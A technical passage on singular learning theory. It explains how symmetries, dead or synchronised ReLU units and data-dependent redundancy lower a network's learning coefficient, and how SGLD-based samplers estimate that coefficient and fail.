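| 5 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 80 | 5 | 25 |

Adding layers lowers λ, because it gives the network more ways to produce zero, but only up to four matrices. For a target of rank 4, λ is 8 in every row. The multiplicity m grows irregularly and can become large. With ten matrices and n = 100,000, the two terms of the free-energy formula nearly cancel, since λ log n is about 57.6 nats and (m − 1) log log n is about 58.6. The formula is therefore of little use for a network this deep with this much data.

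### Why linear networks are a mild case

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi set out to understand Aoyagi's formula geometrically. The set of weight matrices with a given product usually has many pieces of different dimensions. They calculate the codimension of the largest pieces and find that it is exactly twice Aoyagi's λ. For a general model, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ, so they describe deep linear networks as "mildly singular". Their proof compares the two formulas term by term and gives no separate reason why they should agree. (They print the multiplicity without the final 1 in Aoyagi's expression. That cannot be right, since it would make m zero for the product of two 4 × 4 matrices.)

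The calculation also shows that, for the zero target, the codimension does not depend on the order of the widths. A network with widths 4, 2, 4 has 16 weights, and one with widths 2, 4, 4 has 24, but both have λ = 3.5. The order does change the shape of the optimal set. With widths 2, 3, 2 it has two pieces, both of codimension 4. With widths 2, 2, 3 it has two pieces of codimension 4 and one of codimension 6. The number of largest pieces does not determine the multiplicity m. The ten-matrix network in the table has 210 largest pieces and m = 25.

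The equality implies that K grows quadratically in every direction leaving a largest piece at any of its smooth points. If K grew more slowly in some direction, then by the bounds of the previous section the local coefficient there would be less than half the codimension, and so would the global λ, which the theorem rules out. Kurumadani uses smooth points to obtain upper bounds on λ for general models. For a matrix product, the best such bound equals λ, so one can find λ by counting dimensions, without resolving any singularity.

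This isn't possible in networks with nonlinear units. In the tanh network with one input, 128 hidden units and the zero target, half the codimension is 64, but λ is 5.65. Higher-order flatness accounts for that gap. In a linear network, it never lowers λ below what the flat directions imply.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove the equality only for the global λ, but they expect it to hold at every optimal parameter. The tables above agree with this for two matrices, since each local coefficient is half the codimension of the largest piece through the point. Hitchcock and Hoogland state a local formula for any depth when all the layers have the same width. They say that λ is lowest at the analogues of the balanced parameter, where every matrix has the rank of the target and the spare channels are zero throughout. They also say that these parameters have multiplicity greater than one, but Aoyagi's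 formula gives m = 1 for the product of two 4 × 4 matrices with the zero target.

Deep linear networks are a convenient test for sampling estimates of λ because the exact values are known. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn against extrapolating from such tests, since other models can have stronger degeneracy than these networks do.

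## Redundancy that depends on the data

The loss gap K is an average over the inputs in the data. A parameter change that alters the network's function only on other inputs leaves K at zero, so the narrower the data, the larger the optimal set. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list three sources of this freedom in ReLU networks: linear dependence among a layer's activations, linear dependence among the gradients passed back to a layer, and units that switch on for the same inputs. They call the list a starting point. The sources overlap, so adding up the freedom from each can give the wrong total.

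### Dead units

A ReLU unit is dead if no input in the data activates it. Normally distributed inputs would activate any unit with nonzero incoming weights, so suppose that the running example discards inputs more than 5 units from the origin, about 0.5% of them. Hidden unit i is then dead whenever b_i < −5·|A_i|, where |A_i| is the length of its row of incoming weights. Because the inequality is strict, the unit stays dead under any small enough change to its weights, so all 16 of its parameters are flat. Rescaling had already made one of them redundant, so each dead unit lowers λ by 15/2 = 7.5. A unit with zero outgoing weights or a duplicated unit lowers λ by less.

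With three dead units, the other 17 still contribute 15 quadratic directions each, so

λ = (17 × 15)/2 = 127.5.

Deeper networks have more redundancies of this kind. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that a unit beyond the first hidden layer is dead for every possible input if its bias and incoming weights are all negative, because its inputs from the previous layer are never negative. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, add that if two units in adjacent layers are never active together, the weight between them has no effect, which frees one direction. A later ReLU can also cut off everything an earlier unit contributes, as in the seven-parameter network from the section on continuous symmetries.

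### Inputs and activations in a subspace

Now suppose that the inputs also lie in a 6-dimensional subspace of the 10-dimensional input space. The part of A_i perpendicular to that subspace multiplies only zeros, so each live unit gains four flat directions. If the 17 creases still cut through the data in different places, each live unit has six incoming weights that matter, a bias, five outgoing weights and one rescaling. It contributes (6 + 1 + 5 − 1)/2 = 5.5, and

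λ = 17 × 5.5 = 93.5.

Bushnaq and colleagues state the general rule that each linear dependence among a layer's activations frees one direction for every unit in the next layer. The activations include the constant 1 that multiplies the biases, so a unit that always outputs the same nonzero number also creates a dependence. Applying the rule directly to the example gives 4 × 20 = 80 free directions and a λ of 87.5. This λ is too low because 12 of those directions belong to the dead units, whose parameters were already free.

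| Case | Flat directions | λ |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 units live, inputs fill all 10 dimensions | 20 | 150 |
| Three dead units | 48 + 17 = 65 | 127.5 |
| Inputs in 6 dimensions, no dead units | 20 + 80 = 100 | 110 |
| Both | 48 + 17 + 68 = 133 | 93.5 |

The overlap also means that each mechanism's share of the reduction depends on which we count first. The dead units lower λ by 22.5 if we count them first and by 16.5 if we count them after the subspace.

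Dependence among the gradients passed back to a layer is a less reliable sign of a lower learning coefficient. Each such dependence gives the Hessian one zero eigenvalue for each of the layer's input activations, but Bushnaq and colleagues warn that higher-order terms can still make the loss rise along these directions. For example, when the product of two 4 × 2 matrices is fitted to a zero target, the whole Hessian is zero at the origin, yet λ is 3.5.

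For attention heads, the same issue appears as the condition behind the matrix-product formulas of Varadarajan and colleagues. Let h_i be the vector at position i, let C be the product of the query and key matrices, and let ΔC be a change to it. To second order, the loss responds to the change through

Q(ΔC) = (1/k)·E Var_J[h_iᵀ·ΔC·h_J],

where position J follows the teacher's attention probabilities. The formulas require Q(ΔC) to be at least a positive multiple of ‖ΔC‖². This fails if some nonzero ΔC changes no attention score, or adds the same number to all the scores in a row, which the softmax ignores. Both happen when the vectors span too few dimensions. Take a head of width 64 reading vectors of length 768, and suppose that the vectors, and the differences between them, span only 500 dimensions. If the product still has rank 64 on that subspace, the effective d is 500. Then λ is (2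 × 500 × 64 − 64²)/2 = 29,952, well below the 47,104 that holds when the vectors fill the space.

### Units that are always on

A unit with b_i > 5·|A_i| is active on every input, so its ReLU has no effect. If k units are always active, their contribution to the output is the matrix product B_S·U_S·x̃, where B_S is a 5 × k matrix of outgoing weights and U_S is a k × 11 matrix of incoming weights and biases. The loss depends on these 16k parameters only through the 5 × 11 product B_S·U_S. If this product has the highest possible rank, r = min(k, 5), the group contributes r(16 − r)/2 to λ.

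| Always-active units k | Quadratic directions | Contribution to λ | The same number of units with creases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 28 | 14 | 15 |
| 3 | 39 | 19.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 55 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 55 | 27.5 | 150 |

A single always-active unit does not lower λ. For k up to 5, a group of k always-active units has k² symmetry directions. The rescalings account for k of these, and the other k(k − 1) lower λ by k(k − 1)/2. Beyond five units, the product already has full rank, and each further unit adds nothing to λ. If the product has lower rank, λ comes from the formulas for a matrix product wider than its target.

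Counting symmetries gives the wrong answer in the last row because invertible 20 × 20 matrices have 400 dimensions, more than the network's 320 parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues correct for this by replacing the number of units with the dimension that the units' pre-activations (the inputs to the ReLU) span. That dimension is 11 here, which gives 121 directions. Dependent activations free another 45 (nine dependences times five outputs), for a total of 166, but the true number is 320 − 55 = 265. The correction misses the freedom that comes from 20 units feeding only five outputs. The orbit formula from the section on continuous symmetries, k² − (k − p)(k − q) with k = 20, p = 5 and q = 11, gives the correct number.

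### Units that switch together

Two units are synchronised if they are active on exactly the same inputs. On those inputs they behave like a pair of always-active units, so mixing them with an invertible 2 × 2 matrix does not change the network's output. A block of s synchronised units (s up to 5 in the running example) lowers λ by s(s − 1)/2 if the inputs that activate the block span all the input dimensions.

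When the inputs fill a region without gaps, two synchronised units must share the same crease, which is the duplicated-unit case from the section on singular points. Their creases can differ if the data have gaps. For example, with one input and one output, the network's graph is a chain of straight segments, and two of its kinks can lie in the same gap between data points. Each kink has a position and a change of slope, so the pair has four numbers. The data determine only the slope and intercept of the line beyond the gap, which leaves two free directions, in agreement with 2² − 2 = 2.

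If the data form c separate clusters and no crease passes through any of them, the running example computes one affine map on each cluster, and each map is described by 55 numbers. Then λ is at most 27.5c, regardless of the number of hidden units.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that if two attention heads in a layer synchronise, meaning they have the same attention pattern on all the data, their value and output matrices can be mixed without changing the model's outputs on that data. For heads of width 64, this adds 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions to the 4,096 that each head's value and output matrices always have. One synchronised pair in GPT-2 small would lower the upper bound on λ by half of 8,192, or 4,096.

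### Kinks that slide

A kink can move without changing the function if the two linear pieces that meet there have the same slope. The simplest case is a unit with zero outgoing weights, whose kink can lie anywhere, but this redundancy holds for every input and so does not depend on the data.

A version that depends on the data needs two units that face opposite ways across the same crease. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, their kinks cancel if their outgoing weights are opposite, and the pair computes a linear function. Moving the shared crease changes this function, but always-active units can compensate if there are enough of them for the product of their weight matrices to have rank 5. The pair then adds 15 quadratic directions instead of 30, which lowers λ by 7.5. The crease can move freely only while the compensating units stay active on all the data. In deeper networks, this freedom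 can also end when the kink reaches the next crease.

### Finding these redundancies in a network

The quickest check is to record how often each unit is active. A rate of 0 suggests a dead unit and a rate of 1 suggests an always-active one. Comparing on–off patterns between pairs of units finds the synchronised ones. If a unit stays off on all N sampled inputs, its true activation rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so a sample of 20,000 inputs cannot distinguish a dead unit from one that fires once in 100,000. A layer's activation vectors, with the constant 1 included, span a subspace whose dimension is the number of nonzero eigenvalues of their average outer product. In practice small eigenvalues are never exactly zero, and a later section covers directions that are only nearly flat.

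The most complete check is the rank of the Jacobian over the data. Grigsby and colleagues call this rank the batch functional dimension for a given set of inputs, and they call its largest value over all finite sets of inputs the functional dimension. In the running example, the functional dimension is 300 at a typical parameter. With three dead units, the rank over the data is 255, and it falls to 187 when the inputs also lie in the 6-dimensional subspace. If the rank is the same at all nearby parameters, λ is half that rank.

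The rank concerns the network's outputs, so the trained parameter need not minimise the training loss. It corresponds to what Bushnaq and colleagues call the behavioural loss, the mean squared distance between the outputs at w and those at the trained parameter. The learning coefficient of this loss is at least as large as that of the training loss, because two different functions can have the same training loss.

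The number of inputs limits the measured rank. Each input adds at most as much rank as the network has outputs, so with five outputs a rank of 300 needs at least 60 inputs, and 300 well-chosen inputs are enough. For random inputs with positive density everywhere, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that the rank falls short of its maximum with probability at most 4/(Np), given N ≥ 2n*/p inputs. Here n* is the smallest number of inputs that can reach the maximum rank, and p is the probability of the least likely activation pattern. In a network with many units p can be tiny, which makes the guarantee weak. Adding inputs until the rank stops rising is a more practical test.

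### Measured ranks in random and trained networks

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick measured the functional dimension of random ReLU networks with one output. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 sets of weights from a standard initialisation and used normally distributed inputs, 100 times as many as the maximum possible rank. The table gives the share of networks that reached this maximum, at which rescalings are the only continuous redundancy.

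| Width of input and hidden layers | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Extra redundancy is therefore common even before training and with inputs that cover the whole space. Widening only the hidden layers, with the input dimension kept at 5, lowered the share slightly. Where many networks reached the maximum, the distribution of ranks had several peaks, about one layer width apart. The paper argues that dead units probably don't explain this spacing, because a dead unit lowers the rank by twice the width. That figure holds for a unit between two wide layers. A dead unit in the last hidden layer, which feeds a single output, lowers the rank by only the width plus one, so dead units there could explain the peaks.

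Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of equal width and a softmax output to classify 6,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. They computed the rank on those images, on 20,000 test images and on random Gaussian inputs. At width 30, the network has 25,720 parameters and 90 rescalings, so the maximum rank is 25,630. On Gaussian inputs, the rank fell from this maximum to 24,769 after 3,000 epochs. The drop of 861 is nearly ten times the number of rescalings. One dead unit in the first layer would account for 814 of it (784 incoming weights, one bias and 30 outgoing weights, minus the one rescaling already subtracted). In most of their other runs, the final rank on Gaussian inputs was at or very near the maximum.

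The rank on the training images fell throughout training, and the rank on the test images fell more slowly. Across the widths tested, both stayed below the rank on Gaussian inputs, and the gap grew with the number of parameters. The images themselves probably explain part of the gap, since any pixel that is black in every image leaves one weight in each first-layer unit with no effect on the outputs for those images.

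Two features of the experiment exaggerate the effect on the training images. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so 6,000 images can give a rank of at most 54,000, and at widths of 60 and above the maximum rank exceeds this limit. The derivatives of a softmax also shrink toward zero as the network becomes confident, and numerical rank routines discard singular values below a tolerance. Some of the decline during training may therefore come from directions that are only nearly flat. The sample-size limit cannot explain the gap at smaller widths, where networks with more than 21,185 parameters had a lower rank on the training images than on the test images.

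### What the theory loses with ReLU

The volume law rests on K being analytic, and with ReLU it is not, even at ordinary parameters. Take one unit without a bias, with incoming weights of length 1, outgoing weight 1 and normally distributed inputs. If the incoming weights make an angle θ with those of the target, a standard integral gives

K = θ²/4 − θ³/(6π) + …

Rotating the weights in either direction gives a positive θ, so the cubic term is |θ|³ and the third derivative of K jumps at the target. This does not change the learning coefficient, because K lies between two positive multiples of θ². Every value of λ for the running example relies on this kind of comparison, which does not require K to be analytic.

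Sometimes no such comparison with an analytic function exists. Let the running example have its original, untruncated normal inputs. A unit that no input activates must then have A_i = 0 and b_i ≤ 0. Close to such a parameter, with b_i negative, K grows like exp(−b_i²/(2|A_i|²)), which is smaller than any power of |A_i|. The condition K ≤ ε therefore allows |A_i| up to about |b_i|/√(2 log 1/ε), and since A_i has ten entries, the volume shrinks by a factor of about (log 1/ε)^(−5). With three such units the low-loss volume is roughly

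V(ε) ≈ c·ε^127.5·(log 1/ε)^(−15).

The exponent is again 127.5, but the logarithm has a negative power, which no positive integer m can produce. This factor adds about 15 log log n to the free energy, or 39 nats at n = 1,000,000. At the same n, the smaller λ lowers the free energy by 311 nats compared with a network whose 20 units are all in use.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show that, for a fixed, finite set of inputs, parameter space splits, apart from a set of volume zero, into finitely many open pieces. On each piece, the activation pattern on those inputs is constant, the outputs are analytic in the parameters, and the Jacobian has constant rank. So at almost every parameter, the gap measured on those inputs has λ equal to half the rank and m = 1. But training may well lead to exceptional parameters, such as those with duplicated units.

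The pieces are also too small to describe a Bayesian learner's behavior on the same data. A crease can move a distance of order 1/n before it crosses one of the n inputs, but n noisy observations locate it only to within about 1/√n. The plausible positions of a single crease therefore span around √n pieces, or about 1,000 for a million inputs.

The statistical results have less support than the volume calculations. Watanabe's free-energy theorem assumes analyticity, and so does his proof that sampling estimates of λ become unbiased as n grows. Hitchcock and Hoogland state the unbiasedness result only under what they call the fundamental conditions of the theory. Applying either result to ReLU networks, which are not analytic, is a plausible extrapolation. Smooth activations such as GELU and tanh avoid this problem, but their units are never exactly dead or linear, so the redundancies in this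 section are only approximate in those networks.

### When the inputs widen

Redundancy that depends on the data disappears when new inputs reach previously empty directions or half-spaces. The table shows how the running example changes if the inputs become normally distributed in all ten dimensions.

| Redundancy | Reduction in λ | With wider inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dead unit with b_i < −5·\|A_i\|, A_i ≠ 0 and nonzero outgoing weights | 7.5 | disappears, though the unit fires on fewer than 3 in 10 million inputs |
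| Inputs in a 6-dimensional subspace, 17 live units | 34 | disappears, however small the spread in the other four dimensions |
| s always-active units, s ≤ 5, A_i ≠ 0 | s(s − 1)/2 | disappears |
| s synchronised units, s ≤ 5, creases in a gap | s(s − 1)/2 | disappears unless the creases coincide |
| Unit with zero outgoing weights | 5 | stays |
| Rescaling of a ReLU unit | 1/2 | stays |

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues observed the same pattern on MNIST. When they trained on images with added Gaussian noise, the rank over the data could reach its maximum.

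The freed weights determine how the network behaves on the new inputs, since the data never constrained them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay makes this less dangerous. It pushes weights that don't affect the loss toward zero, so the trained network tends to ignore directions absent from the training data.

Narrowing the inputs has the opposite effect. If we keep only the inputs on which some live unit is off, that unit is dead on the remaining data. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses this kind of redundancy to break a network into parts, by finding directions in parameter space that can be removed on some inputs without changing the output. The paper contrasts this method with the data-refined learning coefficient that Wang and colleagues defined in 2024, which measures redundancy on a subset of inputs chosen in advance.

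## Measuring the coefficient and dividing up the shortfall

We can compute λ exactly for only a few special models. For others, we can estimate it by sampling parameters near the trained one and recording how far the loss rises. The estimate λ̂ gives only the total shortfall from P/2. To divide the shortfall among the kinds of redundancy, we also need g, the dimension of the symmetry orbit, and J, the rank of the Jacobian over the data.

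### The estimator

Let w* be the trained parameter and L_n(w) the average loss on n data points. Lau and colleagues define

λ̂ = nβ·(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

Here E is an average over random parameters w whose density is proportional to

exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²).

Lowering the inverse temperature β lets w reach higher losses. The γ term pulls w back toward w*, and it replaces the small ball in the definition of the local coefficient.

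The volume law explains why this average returns λ. If the low-loss volume is ε^λ, then under a density proportional to exp(−nβK) the loss gap K follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. If the multiplicity m exceeds 1, the same calculation gives λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ) to leading order, so the estimate approaches λ slowly from below as nβ grows.

The usual choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe, who showed that at this temperature the average of n·L_n(w) matches the free energy in its two leading terms. Lau and colleagues extend the result to the density with the spring. The coefficient in their version could differ from λ, but they conjecture that the two agree for suitable γ. A random term that depends on the data set also changes λ̂ by an amount of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 2 for λ = 127.5 and n = 1,000,000.

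The sampling depends on n and β only through their product nβ, which is about 72,400 at n = 1,000,000. The examples below use this value of nβ unless stated otherwise.

### The sampling loop

Lau and colleagues sample the parameters with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches with added noise.

1. Set w = w* and compute L_n(w*) on all the data.
2. Draw a batch of data and compute its average loss L_B(w) and the gradient ∇L_B(w).
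3. Record L_B(w).
4. Replace w by w + (η/2)·[γ(w* − w) − nβ·∇L_B(w)] + √η·ξ, where η is the step size and ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and discard the losses from the early part of the run, called the burn-in.
6. Average the other losses, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

Each pass takes about as much computation as one training step. Furman and Lau compared this loop with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step and corrects its numerical errors. On a small ReLU network, the two methods' results agreed for every dataset size from 100 to 100,000.

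The last step multiplies any error in the subtracted baseline by nβ. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the loss of the first batch as the baseline, which is reliable only when the labels have almost no noise. In the running example, with unit noise on five outputs, the loss of a 500-point batch at w* has a standard error of about 0.07. Multiplying by nβ gives an error of about 5,000 in a coefficient near 130.

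Replacing the labels with the trained network's own outputs removes the problem. The loss is then the behavioural loss from the previous section, which is zero at w*, so w* is always a minimum.

### Choosing the settings

A single quadratic direction shows what each setting does. If K rises as ½hx² along a direction x, the density has precision a = nβh + γ there, and in equilibrium the direction adds

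½·nβh/(nβh + γ)

to λ̂. This is close to 1/2 when nβh is much larger than γ and close to 0 when it is much smaller. A strong spring therefore hides real curvature. A weak one lets the chain drift into other basins. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the same compromise, with γ set low enough to capture the volume of the minimum and high enough to exclude its neighbours.

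The finite step size inflates the variance of x by a factor of 1/(1 − ηa/4), and the chain diverges when ηa reaches 4. If the chain starts from w*, the direction's contribution is within a fraction exp(−ηat) of its equilibrium value after t steps. A large step overestimates the contribution of steep directions, and a short chain underestimates that of shallow ones. For example, if η inflates the variance of the steepest direction by 11% and the burn-in lasts 45,000 steps, only directions with at least 1/6,000 of the steepest direction's precision reach 95% of equilibrium.

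Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. On about one step in twenty, they compute the probability that a corrected sampler would accept the move, and they adjust the step size, aiming for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average is lower, the step should be smaller, though their appendix states the reverse. They extend the chain until the recorded loss stops rising, because even a slow rise can mean a large underestimate of the coefficient. In their experiments on deep linear networks, they discard the first 90% of each run.

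| Model in Lau and colleagues | γ | Step size η | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 1,000 or 10,000 parameters | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 |
| Deep linear, about 100,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 |
| Deep linear, about 1 million | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 |
| Deep linear, about 10 or 100 million | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 |
| ResNet-18 on small photographs | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,500 to 3,000 |
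| ReLU network on MNIST, 1.9 million | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 400 |
| Two-layer attention-only transformer, 3.4 million | 100 | 10⁻³ | 200 |

The chains for the nonlinear networks are much shorter than those for the large linear networks, but only the linear networks have known coefficients to check the estimates against.

### The benchmark on deep linear networks

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark from deep linear networks with equal layer widths, where they can compute the local coefficient at the sampled parameter exactly. Their "special" parameters are the most degenerate and correspond to the balanced parameter in the matrix example. Their "generic" parameters have randomly chosen ranks and are usually less degenerate. Finding the exact coefficient at a generic parameter requires solving integer optimisation problems, which limits those tests to networks of about 10,000 parameters. Tests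 at special parameters go up to 100 million. Each run uses one chain of 50,000 steps with γ = 1, n = 1,000,000 and batches of 500.

The five samplers compared are SGLD, RMSPropSGLD, AdamSGLD, SGHMC and SGNHT. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD are versions of SGLD with adaptive step sizes, which divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. AdamSGLD also smooths the gradient over time. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum, and SGNHT also adjusts its friction as it runs.

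Hitchcock and Hoogland score each run by its relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, so a positive error is an underestimate. At special parameters, all five samplers reach an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of SGLD chains diverge at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers stay accurate over a wider range of step sizes, with less scatter, and rank networks by λ more reliably. Their advantage is clearest at 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000. Hitchcock and Hoogland publish the errors as plots, so there is no table of percentages to apply to another network.

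When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD returns estimates orders of magnitude above P/2, and its loss trace spikes. AdamSGLD's estimates degrade gradually, with little warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the abrupt failure an advantage because a user who doesn't know the true λ can still notice it. On single attention heads of a four-layer transformer, RMSPropSGLD again gave steadier estimates and failed visibly, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate.

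In the smaller networks that allow both kinds of parameter, every sampler's estimates of λ varied more at special parameters than at generic ones. SGLD underestimated λ at special parameters but was accurate at generic ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD overestimated λ at generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain why. The momentum samplers did best overall. Each sampler ran at the step size that gave the best average accuracy. Finding that step size requires knowing λ, so errors on an ordinary network are likely to be larger.

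No theorem explains these successes. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly. Langevin samplers without a correction step can diverge on such gradients, and the usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient doesn't grow this fast. The chains evidently work because they stay near w*, but Hitchcock and Hoogland leave open what determines the region a chain explores.

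### Dividing up the shortfall

With λ̂ in hand, the attribution goes in this order.

1. Start from P/2.
2. Count the dimension g of the symmetry orbit through w* and subtract g/2.
3. Compute J, the rank of the Jacobian over the data. The number of directions still unexplained is R = P − g − J.
4. Check that λ̂ lies between J/2 and (P − g + J)/4, the bounds derived in the section on crossings and cusps.
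5. Compute κ = (λ̂ − J/2)/R, the average contribution of an unexplained direction.

If κ is near 0, these directions are flat. If it is near 1/4, K grows like a fourth power along them. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

P/2 − λ̂ = g/2 + (1/2 − κ)·R.

The symmetries account for g/2 of the shortfall, and the second term combines the effects of singular points and redundancy that depends on the data. Third-power growth of the loss at a ReLU crease gives a κ of 1/3, above the usual range, and sixth-power growth in tanh networks gives 1/6. An intermediate κ is ambiguous, because a mixture of flat and quartic directions can have the same average as directions that are all somewhat flatter than quartic.

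When R is zero, there is nothing left to determine in steps 4 and 5. The coefficient is J/2, provided the rank is constant nearby, and λ̂ is only a test of the sampler.

The table shows the procedure's results for three cases with known coefficients. The first two use the product of 4 × 2 matrices with a rank-1 target, one at the balanced parameter and the other at a parameter where the spare column of A is nonzero. The third is the running ReLU example with three dead units.

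| | Matrix product, balanced | Matrix product, spare column in use | ReLU, three dead units |
|---|---|---|---|
| P/2 | 8 | 8 | 160 |
| g | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| J | 7 | 10 | 255 |
| R | 6 | 2 | 45 |
| Range for λ | 3.5 to 5 | 5 to 5.5 | 127.5 to 138.75 |
| True λ | 5 | 5 | 127.5 |
| κ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall due to symmetry | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Shortfall due to the rest | 1.5 | 1 | 22.5 |

At the balanced parameter, κ = 1/4 correctly indicates fourth-order growth in the six directions. This growth comes from the single term |V|²·|S|², where V and S have three components each, rather than from six separate quartics. The term vanishes on two pieces, V = 0 and S = 0. A typical point on either piece has three flat directions and three quadratic ones, which also average to 1/4. In the second column, w* already lies on one of the pieces, and the procedure classifies the unexplained directions as flat.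 Both results are correct for the geometry at w*, and λ = 5 in both cases.

Varadarajan and colleagues derived the coefficient at the balanced parameter and left comparing it with sampled estimates to future work. For the gap |u|² + |V|²·|S|², where u has seven components, we can predict the result of ideal sampling by integrating out S and then V. With γ = 1, this would give λ̂ ≈ 4.91 and κ ≈ 0.235. The estimate λ̂ is about 0.09 below the coefficient because the multiplicity is 2.

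A spring that is too weak can spoil the estimate for a dead unit. For example, a dead unit with incoming weights of length 1 and a bias of −8 comfortably satisfies the condition b_i < −5·|A_i|. With γ = 1, each of its flat parameters wanders by about 1, so the ten incoming weights together reach a length of about 3.3 and the unit fires on roughly 1% of the inputs. The sampler has then left the region where the unit is redundant, and λ̂ no longer measures the coefficient at w*. With γ = 100, the parameters wander by only 0.1 and the unit stays dead. The stronger spring adds little error, since a quadratic direction with curvature 0.05 still contributes 0.487 instead of 0.5.

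The bounds for λ are R/4 apart, so the error in λ̂ must be much smaller than R/4 to distinguish flat directions from quartic ones. For the ReLU example R/4 is 11.25, about 9% of λ, so an estimate that is 9% too high would make flat directions look quartic. Large attention heads can tolerate a larger relative error. A query–key pair the size of GPT-2 small's, with a target that uses 32 of its 64 channels, has J = 48,128 and R = 47,104, so λ lies between 24,064 and 35,840. The exact λ is 35,712, and with an error of 10% the directions would still look much closer to quartic than to flat.

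In the benchmark, SGLD underestimates the coefficient at highly degenerate parameters, which makes quartic directions look flatter than they are. The adaptive samplers overestimate it at generic parameters, which makes flat directions look curved.

### Checking the attribution

Deleting the dead units and sampling again tests whether they cause part of the shortfall. In the ReLU example, this leaves P = 272, g = 17 and J = 255, so R is zero and λ is exactly 127.5. The estimate should be the same as before. If it drops, the units were probably becoming active again during the original run. Any difference between the new estimate and 127.5 is sampling error, so this run also calibrates the sampler on the network itself.

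Fixing the scale of each ReLU unit tests the symmetry count. Freezing one nonzero incoming weight in each of the 20 units removes 20 parameters and 20 orbit dimensions without changing λ. For a matrix product with full-rank factors, freezing an invertible k × k block of one factor does the same for the k² symmetry directions. Since λ stays the same in both cases, a change in λ̂ indicates that the step size or the spring term was distorting the estimate along the orbits.

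Estimating λ̂ again on a wider range of inputs shows which redundancy depends on the inputs. This is easy with the behavioural loss, because new inputs need no labels. In the ReLU example, an ordinary normal sample would not reveal the dead units, because they almost never fire on it. Inputs chosen to activate those units work better, and λ̂ should then rise by up to 7.5 for each unit they activate.

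Repeating the estimate at several values of nβ guards against a more misleading error. The table shows how much one direction contributes to λ̂ when γ = 1, computed from the densities above for an ideal sampler. For the crossing, it shows the average contribution of the six components of V and S.

| nβ | Flat | K = w⁴ | Crossing, K = \|V\|²·\|S\|² | K = ½·10⁻⁴·w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.045 |
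| 10,000 | 0 | 0.249 | 0.232 | 0.250 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.455 |

At nβ = 10,000, a weakly curved quadratic direction looks exactly like a quartic one, and the two can be distinguished only by varying nβ. The crossing drifts upward very slowly, and noise would hide the drift in a large network, so this check rarely reveals the multiplicity. The step size must shrink in inverse proportion to nβ, or the steep directions become unstable.

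### How the measurement fails

| Sign | Usual cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| λ̂ above P/2 | step size too large | reduce η, or use RMSPropSGLD |
| λ̂ below zero | w* is not a minimum, or the chain found a lower basin | train further, raise γ, or use the behavioural loss |
| Infinite or undefined values | chain has diverged | reduce η and lengthen the chain |
| Loss trace still rising | chain too short | add steps and discard more of the run |
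| λ̂ changes when units are rescaled | incoming and outgoing weights of very different size | balance the units, or adapt the step to each parameter |
| κ below 0 or well above 1/4 | sampling error, or a poor cutoff for J | recompute J with the cutoff below |

An estimate above P/2 must be wrong, because redundancy can only lower λ. The step size is the first thing to check. A very small nβ can also push the estimate above P/2 if the loss grows only linearly far from the minimum, because a direction with K proportional to |w| contributes 1 instead of 1/2.

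Negative estimates are an extreme case of an error that often goes unnoticed. If the loss at w* is above the minimum of its basin by some amount, λ̂ falls by nβ times that amount. In the running example, an excess of 0.001 per data point lowers the estimate by about 72, from 127.5 to about 55. The only sign of the error would be that 55 is below J/2. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the need for a minimum by measuring how far the predictions move from those of the trained network, as the behavioural loss does. It estimates the low-loss volume from a few samples, without waiting for a long chain to settle. However, the volume at one tolerance depends on both λ and the constant c, so it cannot replace λ̂ in the attribution.

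Discarding the failed runs introduces its own bias. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand in their image-model experiments and report that such cases were rare. When many chains diverge, as with SGLD in the benchmark, the remaining chains may differ systematically from the discarded ones.

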